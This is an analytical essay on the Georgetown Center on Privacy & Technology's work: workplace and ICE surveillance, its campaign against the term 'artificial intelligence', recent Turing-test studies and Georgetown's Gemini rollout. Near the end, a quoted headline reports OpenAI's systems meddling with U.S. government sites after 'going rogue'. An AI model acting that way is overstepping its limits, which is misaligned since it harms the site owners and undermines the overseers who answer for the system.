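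The interviews are more useful for showing how monitoring works. Managers told workers that a tool called REX would digitize production and improve food safety. Workers said it was mostly monitoring their performance, and one of them ended up on a list for being 75 scans short of a target nobody had mentioned. Employees who pick online orders have their units per hour tracked, and the slowest face discipline. Pickers can get in trouble if helping customers slows them down, since no metric counts this help. These few accounts show that such things happen in some stores, but not in how many, and the zine includes no reply from Whole Foods or Amazon.

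The paper goes further and says that companies disrupt workers' relationships "on purpose". A survey of workers can't establish what managers intended. Better evidence is that Whole Foods reportedly used employee data to give each store a "risk score" for unionization, though this shows only that the company was watching for unions. Workers at a Philadelphia store still voted in 2025 to form the chain's first union, so surveillance didn't make organizing impossible.

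Larger studies make parts of this more believable. A national survey by the Washington think tank Equitable Growth (2024) found that most US workers reported some electronic monitoring and that monitoring for discipline was bad for their health. In public comments that the GAO summarized the same year, unions said monitoring could discourage organizing. But neither those comments nor the center's survey measured that effect, so whether monitoring reduces organizing, and by how much, is still unknown.

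### From limiting surveillance to opposing it

The center's mission statement used to be about exposing and mitigating the harms of surveillance, but in the 2026 zine the center describes itself as "dedicated to exposing and opposing government and corporate surveillance". Mitigating harms implies accepting that some surveillance will continue, which opposing surveillance does not.

This is closer to Tucker's own position. She takes what she calls an abolitionist perspective in criticizing "carceral technology", roughly the tools that police, prisons and immigration authorities use to watch and confine people. Modern abolitionists take their name from the movement against slavery and want things like housing and health care to replace much of what prisons and police now do. They generally judge a reform by whether it reduces those institutions' power. By that standard, an accuracy rule for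 face recognition could make things worse, because a department that passed the test could defend its searches more easily.

*American Dragnet* was only partly abolitionist. Its first recommendation was that Congress make far fewer people deportable by creating a path to citizenship, cutting back the criminal grounds for deportation and setting a time limit on deportations. It acknowledged that these changes did not deal with surveillance directly, but said they would remove much of ICE's reason to watch people. It also called on ICE to end its bulk collection of license photos, license plate images, and motor vehicle and utility records, and to stop buying large datasets from data brokers.

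Their other proposals were for conventional regulation. They wanted Congress to prohibit immigration authorities from using motor vehicle data, or at least to require a warrant or court order. Another law, modeled on census confidentiality, would protect information that undocumented people give to federal programs. They also wanted states to restrict data sharing by purpose and audit ICE's access. So in 2022, with Tucker as an author, the center still thought that good laws could do a lot.

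By May 2025, the Center on Privacy & Technology had lost confidence in that approach. Its *Foreword, May 2025*, written for a new release of *American Dragnet*, calls it "soothing nonsense" to hope that policy change would save anyone under the current Congress and President Trump. Although the Center is an investigative group, the foreword also contends that there is "nothing left to be revealed or exposed".

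The center re-released the 2022 findings without updating them, though it was "confident" that ICE now had driver and utility records on a much higher share of people. That's plausible because DHS had been seeking tax, unemployment and even elementary school records, but the center hadn't measured it. The foreword's contract figures are better supported. ICE awarded the data company Palantir $30 million in April 2025 to track people's movements in "near real-time", and DHS had signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon in 2024, before Trump's election. The center also claimed that collecting data on almost everyone was the "clear purpose" of DHS's programs. Its records show what the programs could do, but they are weaker evidence of why the government built them.

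The foreword defines privacy as a right to come together more than a right to be left alone. The Whole Foods study, already under way by then, addressed the same concern by examining what workers had stopped saying to each other.

Tucker also criticized ICE's suppliers. In spring 2025, Mother Jones reported on how ICE and the FBI were using Clearview AI, which matches faces against photos collected from the internet. According to the Center on Privacy & Technology's *Our Work*, Tucker told the magazine that Clearview "cares not at all about civil rights" and that its founders might have an agenda "inconsistent with democracy".

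The center has moved furthest from lobbying in its work on employers. *Whole Worker Surveillance* lists workers' organizing rights, explains how to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, and directs readers to a union and two campaign groups, but makes no demands of lawmakers. Other privacy groups still want new rules. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026), published with the National Institute for Workers' Rights, calls on the labor board to presume that the more intrusive forms of electronic surveillance are illegal and to make employers disclose all workplace surveillance. It also supports the Stop Spying Bosses Act.

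### The case for regulated use

ICE did not respond when the Los Angeles Times and FCW, whose story Government Executive carried, asked about *American Dragnet*. The Rhode Island contract gives one official purpose, to "recognize criminal aliens". The government makes a broader case in a joint report by DHS, the Justice Department and the White House science office. According to Biometric Update's *Federal joint agency report on law enforcement use of biometrics released*, the agencies argued that biometric tools could improve public safety and speed up investigations, and made 18 recommendations for improvement. This is a reasonable defense of searching for one dangerous fugitive, but a much less convincing defense of collecting the addresses of most adults.

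Supporters of regulated police use can point to benefits that a ban would give up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* acknowledges that police and child-protection groups have used face recognition to identify suspects, find missing children and support trafficking investigations, but warns that accuracy is much lower on surveillance images. In a statement to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, Kinsey said the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, had brought together police, technology companies and civil society and drawn up a checklist of minimum safeguards for a federal law. Such regulation is close to what the center wanted in 2016.

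*How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that lawmakers should regulate how employers use technology, not the technology itself. A sensor that warns a worker about dangerous machinery collects data, but calling it surveillance could discourage employers from buying it. ITIF agrees that tracking workers off duty goes too far. It also notes that only about 4% of surveyed US companies had adopted advanced workplace technologies by 2021. This is consistent with the finding that most workers are monitored, because the 4% figure covers technologies such as autonomous systems, it counts companies rather than workers, and adoption is highest among large companies.

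The center responds that surveillance tools and data end up being used in ways the rules did not intend. REX was introduced as a food safety tool and became a performance monitor. Oregon stopped giving ICE its driver data, then sold the data to ICE's suppliers. These examples are good evidence that narrow or badly enforced rules fail, but weaker evidence against regulation itself. Wang and colleagues praised Connecticut's privacy rules for gas customers as probably the most protective of their kind.

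Workers seem to want rules too. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *What Do Workers Want* (2025), participants discussed proposals in small groups and questioned a balanced panel of experts. Afterward they strongly supported a right to know about monitoring, limits on location tracking, and bans on off-the-clock surveillance and on productivity monitoring that harms workers' health. These protections would not prevent workers from also forming a union.

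### Life After Data

The center's most ambitious project so far is a one-day public conference on "de-datafication", scheduled for October 6, 2026, at Georgetown Law. Datafication means turning human life into digital data that has economic value. In its announcement, *Life After Data* (2026), the Center on Privacy & Technology asks speakers to imagine a future in which digital data no longer mediates every social, economic and political system, and to work out how to get there. The center treats the end of the digital era as certain and leaves open only how it will end, but the fall of Rome, which it invokes by comparing data centers to the Colosseum, is weak evidence for that certainty.

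Some of the prompts were more practical. In the blog post *De-datafication*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) welcomed the idea and quoted several of them. One was to name something good that now depends on stored digital data and could be rebuilt without it. Another was to say what it would take to build a movement to abandon the internet and start again.

Tucker also planned a bimonthly online series with Tech Policy Press, starting October 22 with the sociologist Alondra Nelson as guest speaker. *Save the Date*, the announcement by the Privacy Center at Georgetown Law and Tech Policy Press, says the series will examine why years of discussion haven't produced laws that keep technology companies in check. Its subjects include power, labor, war and human consciousness, but the hosts specifically don't want to discuss "AI governance".

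## The argument against the term "artificial intelligence"

In March 2022, the center announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence," "AI" and "machine learning" in its own writing. In *Artifice and Intelligence*, Tucker (2022) explained the change as "a creative practice" that she hoped would support intellectual discipline, and said it was not an attempt to create new taboos. She invited others to join.

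### From Turing to the Baldwin Test

Tucker starts with Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and has to work out which is which. Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with the question of whether people can mistake a computer for a person. Tucker thinks he hoped people would stop asking the first question and did not mean the second as a way to answer it, though most readers treat the game as a test of machine intelligence.

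Tucker is only partly right. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026), a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, notes that Turing described his game as "closely related" to the original question. Turing did dismiss that question, but he saw more of a connection between it and his game than Tucker allows.

Turing also made two predictions for the end of the century. He expected computers to play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. He expected people to talk about machines thinking without anyone contradicting them. In 2022 Tucker saw no sign that the first prediction was close to coming true, but she feared that the second already had. Journalists and scholars routinely wrote about machines "judging," "deciding" and "learning."

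Tucker mainly blames marketing. Drawing on the technology critic Meredith Whittaker, she dates the change to 2012, when the image recognition algorithm AlexNet appeared. Companies then rebranded machine learning as AI and sold it as a scientific breakthrough. She argues that the products were new only because companies applied enormous processing power to data that weak regulation had let them collect. Governments were eager customers because they could buy surveillance tools cheaply and without a public debate.

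But the term dates from 1955, when John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender argues that it was a marketing term even then, because McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would tie together diverse problems and appeal to a funder. McCarthy later gave another reason, which the philosopher David Gunkel quotes in an essay on renaming AI. He wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and to avoid having to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, "as a guru" or argue with him.

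Tucker also separates marketing from science too sharply. AlexNet was a research result as well as a selling point. By the time Tucker wrote, Google DeepMind had published its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and two of the system's developers later shared a Nobel Prize for it.

Tucker's evidence about the public comes from *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte et al., 2021), a brief from the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people think about social issues. The researchers interviewed 25 members of the American public for two hours each. Interviewees used "AI" for almost any impressive new device and overlooked older systems such as Google Search. They knew that an algorithm needs good data but didn't understand that its design matters too. They also thought of predictive algorithms as "divination." Tucker sorts most of these misconceptions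 into two groups: people don't know what AI is, and they assume it is smarter than they are.

She doesn't mention that the interviewees mostly welcomed surveillance when they thought it would catch criminals or child abusers, a finding closer to the center's main subject. One interviewee suggested implanting chips in at-risk children.

Twenty-five interviews can show what mistakes people make, but not how common the mistakes are or whether the term "AI" causes them. The "divination" finding was about predictive algorithms, a more specific term that the center's rules would allow, so replacing "AI" with a better name may not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

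Tucker thinks the confusion benefits companies and governments, because people who defer to a machine are less likely to challenge whoever is using it. They also stop asking what it means for human beings to think. She calls that a "liberatory question," and the center believes privacy exists partly to protect people's ability to ask it.

Tucker offers the writer James Baldwin as an alternative to Turing. In *Why I Stopped Hating Shakespeare*, Baldwin recalled blaming the English language for reflecting none of his experience, until he considered that he had only learned to imitate it and had never tried to use it. Tucker calls his attempt to make the language express his own experience "the Baldwin Test." The test can guide a writer, but because it has no judge or score, it can't show whether giving up the term "AI" improved anyone's thinking.

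### The four rules

Tucker gave the center four rules for replacing the terms, with examples:

| Rule | Instead of this | The center might write |
|---|---|---|
| Be specific about what the technology is and how it works | Face recognition uses artificial intelligence | Companies use huge datasets to train algorithms to match images of faces |
| State what company or government secrecy prevents the center from knowing | Employers use AI to analyze workers' emotions | Employers use software advertised as labeling emotions, and its sellers call the method a trade secret |
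| Name the company | States use AI to check the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits | States hire ID.me, which uses Amazon's face matching algorithm, Rekognition |
| Attribute agency to people, never to the technology | Machine learning | Machine training |

Suppose a newspaper prints the sentence "The county's AI flagged her benefits claim as fraud." Under the four rules, it might become:

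> The county pays Acme for software that scores each benefits claim by its resemblance to claims that investigators once labeled fraudulent. Officials froze her payments because her claim scored above a limit they had chosen. Nobody outside Acme knows what raised the score, because the company calls that a trade secret.

The rewrite is much more useful to the woman who lost her benefits. She learns that officials chose the limit, that past investigators' judgments affected her score, and that a company is withholding the explanation. A lawyer could act on each of these facts.

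However, the rewrite lengthens the sentence from 9 words to 51. A reporter on a deadline may not know how the software works or who supplied it, and a reader searching for cases of "AI" in benefits offices won't find this one. The rewrite also makes the process sound more deliberate than it may have been. Acme's engineers chose the data and the goal, but if the software found patterns in old claims, nobody decided which details would count against her.

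It still breaks the fourth rule, because it says the software does the scoring. Tucker's own example does too, since it says the algorithms "match" the faces. It's hard to describe software without saying that it does something.

### What machines can do now

Some of Tucker's argument depends on the limits of machines. In 2022, she wrote that computers were nowhere near meeting Turing's first prediction, were not yet capable of anything similar to human intelligence, and had no capacity to "show up to human beings as friends." Her other complaints, that the term is vague, hides who is responsible and helps companies keep secrets, could be just as true if machines were highly intelligent.

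Her statement about Turing's prediction went out of date within about three years. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025, describes an experiment in which 284 people played five-minute games where a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used slang, judges picked it over the actual human in 73% of games. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, which suggests that they weren't just guessing.

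Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fooled judges 36% of the time. That is well below half, but it means the judges were right in only 64% of games, below Turing's 70%. Undergraduates did better, at about 72%. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the 70% figure was a forecast, not the test's pass mark. It is still the right standard for Tucker's claim because she quoted that prediction.

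Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a limit of 15 minutes. Judges picked the newer GPT-5, with the same persona, as the human in 59% of games.

The researchers wrote the persona, so they deserve some of the credit for these results. In UC San Diego's news release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear humanlike but might be less able to work out how. A Finnish study weakens this objection. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for playing a human, and added only a limit on the length of its answers. They expected it to fail, because models see much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is small, but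 the result is close to chance. Judges who relied on slang and other language cues did especially badly.

People still do better when they can listen. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, found that human judges were correct about 73% of the time.

The claim about friends is harder to test. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's messages, and had friends and colleagues chat with the author and the system together. The participants picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to distinguish that result from chance. Even a perfect score for the system would have shown only that it could imitate a friend.

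None of this proves that machines think. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a dispute among people who think language models have passed the Turing test and show intelligence, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who deny that they have passed. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, partly because only 12% of judges' games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. This fits Tucker's view that the test doesn't settle whether machines think.

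It doesn't support her broader claim that computers can't do anything similar to human intelligence. Bergen notes that AI can now answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can. Someone can still argue that real intelligence requires understanding or experience, but that argument is about what the word means. It gives ordinary readers less reason to think the term is misleading than they had in 2022.

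### Accountability and secrecy

Tucker's argument about responsibility has held up better, but the term "AI" is only a small part of the problem. Bender lists four reasons, from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, why software makes it hard to hold anyone accountable: many people build, buy and use it; licenses deny liability; people accept bugs as normal; and they tend to blame the computer. Changing the vocabulary can help only with the last.

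Regulators can also hold companies responsible while using the term. Bedoya said "AI" throughout his 2023 speech on generative AI and warned companies that they were already liable for the technology. Later that year, the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid and blamed the company rather than the software in its complaint.

The verbs used to describe these systems may matter more than the term "artificial intelligence." The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to a New York Times headline, "OpenAI's Systems Meddled With U.S. Government Sites After Going Rogue," because "going rogue" shifts responsibility away from the people who prompt the systems, often the AI companies themselves. The headline uses "AI" only in the company's name, and it follows the center's third rule by naming the company, so it breaks only the fourth rule.

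But the fourth rule can mislead too. If a company's system does something no employee ordered, it would be false to write that the employees did it. To be fair, a writer would have to state that the company ran the system and that the system did something unexpected.

Albania provides a stronger example of language shifting responsibility. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public contracts, to avoid corruption. Bender argues that this lets officials avoid judgments that voters elected them to make. Saying "Rama's government will use software to choose contractors" would make it much clearer whom to blame for a bad contract.

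The rule about secrecy is useful however capable the technology becomes. The center has often run into secrecy, as when New York police refused its request for face recognition records. Writing "the company won't tell us" tells readers that someone has the answer and could be made to give it. The rule doesn't cover cases where even the developers can't fully explain a system's output. Bender finds such claims of mystery "quite suspect," and companies do have a motive to exaggerate them, but a developer could publish everything about a large model and still be unable to explain one of its answers.

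The center has followed the rules unevenly in its publications since 2022. Its 2025 foreword to *American Dragnet* names Palantir and Paragon and gives the value of their contracts. The 2026 zine on Whole Foods names the company, its owner and a monitoring tool, and describes what managers do with the results. But the announcement of its Life After Data conference says that digital data mediates social, economic and political systems, which attributes the action to the data rather than to the people who collect it.

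### Define the term or drop it?

Tucker and the FrameWorks researchers agree about the problem but not the solution. Conklin and colleagues advised advocates to explain what they mean by "AI," repeat the definition often and start with the social problem instead of the technology, but did not advise dropping the term.

The institute later tested this approach on a much larger scale, through interviews, focus groups and survey experiments with 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, according to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The results in the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) support much of what the center does. Defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data made people less likely to think that it was always accurate or was developing consciousness. Explaining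 the human work behind it made them less likely to believe that it doesn't need humans. The definition alone wasn't enough to make people see that AI can be biased.

The research supports being specific and pointing to the people involved, but it doesn't show that removing the term "AI" adds anything, because the sample messages all kept it. The FrameWorks Institute doesn't report an experiment comparing the same explanation with and without the word. Its latest advice, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), again starts with explaining how AI works and distinguishing it from human intelligence.

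Bender goes further than Tucker by arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers chess programs, translation, face matching and chatbots, which she describes as separate systems built for separate purposes. When they are sold under one name, a fluent chatbot can make unrelated products seem more capable. Her argument was more convincing before companies built general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini, which Georgetown itself describes as working with text, images, audio, video and computer code. Bender still uses the term because she wants to study how the idea affects money, labor and power, which would be difficult without naming it.

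Gunkel agrees that naming is political but doubts most of the proposed replacements. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested "applied statistics," and Bender has promoted the joke acronym SALAMI. Gunkel objects that both describe machine learning but not older systems built on explicit rules of logic. His objection doesn't apply to Tucker, who wants a new description for each case instead of one new label. Gunkel would rather revive "cybernetics," which covers both thermostats and chatbots and avoids arguments about consciousness. He likes that the term is less centered on humans, whereas Tucker wants language that puts humans back in charge.

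The most practical objection to this argument is that lawmakers and the public already use the term. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America agree with Tucker that "AI" is a marketing term. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, written for the two groups, Williams and Winters (2025) write that none of that session's "AI bills" covered everything people call AI. They argue that a vague label makes every bill seem like a vote on technological progress, which helps companies resist regulation. They want each bill to name the technology, setting or harm it regulates, and suggest "automated systems" as the general term. They still use "AI" throughout because the bills they discuss use it.

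This is the better approach for groups that work on legislation. House Republicans recently tried to block all state regulation of AI, and it would have been very hard to oppose them without using the term. The center can avoid it more easily because it now lobbies less than it did in 2016. It can also quote the term when someone else uses it.

### Refusing Gemini at Georgetown

By late 2025, the center was supporting resistance to AI products as well as to the term "artificial intelligence." It hosts the initial work of the Library of Babel Group, a network of educators and others who oppose technology companies' growing influence on education. According to the Center on Privacy & Technology's *The Library of Babel Group* (2025), the group wants to share resources, build "solidarity and resistance practice" and promote education that isn't "bounded by algorithmic logics." Many of its members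 signed an open letter refusing to adopt generative AI in education. The group is named after a Jorge Luis Borges story that the center reads as a warning about "words without thoughts." That warning is close to Baldwin's worry about imitating a language instead of using it.

The page follows the ban on "AI" in its own text, but not the rules that were supposed to replace the term. It doesn't name any technology company or explain what "algorithmic logics" are.

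On February 23, 2026, Georgetown announced that it would give faculty, staff and students access to Gemini. In *Generative AI at Georgetown*, Interim President Robert Groves wrote that the tools would support research, teaching and administrative work, and that faculty would keep control over classroom use. In a second message that day, *Advancing Georgetown’s Human-Centered Approach to AI*, the university promised to teach students to question and govern such tools as well as use them. Joshua Teitelbaum, interim dean of the law school that houses the center, was one of the second message's three signatories.

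In March, Tucker published an open letter on the center's Medium page urging students to refuse Gemini. Her dean had endorsed the policy she was opposing, and she doesn't have tenure.

The university's technology office argues on its Gemini page that students already know AI tools and expect to graduate with the AI skills employers want. Georgetown chose Gemini after a 2025 pilot in which faculty and staff found "great benefit," though it gives no figures. Gemini also works with the Google software that Georgetown already uses, and the university says its contract prevents Google from training models on users' chats and data. The contract addresses one privacy concern but not the center's objection to technology companies shaping education.

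Both sides can cite surveys. The Georgetown Voice, a student magazine, reported that 90% of US college students said they had used AI for academic work. It also reported that nine in ten professors in a January 2026 survey believed AI would weaken students' critical thinking. The first figure supports Georgetown's claim that students already use these tools. The second reflects professors' expectations and doesn't measure AI's effect on students.

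The university's explanation is also a good example of the language Tucker criticizes. It begins with the claim that "modern AI has reshaped" workflows, teaching and employers' expectations. Under the center's fourth rule, the university would have to say that employers changed their expectations and that its leaders chose to offer Gemini in response. Students could then more easily ask whether the leaders had made a good decision.

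For now, refusing is easy for most students because they have to opt in to get a Gemini license, and Georgetown University's *Support and Resources* calls claiming one "generally optional." Refusing may become harder as Georgetown builds AI into its courses. The business school planned a new AI requirement for its MBA students, according to The Hoya's *GU to Integrate Generative AI Into Curricula, University Programs*.
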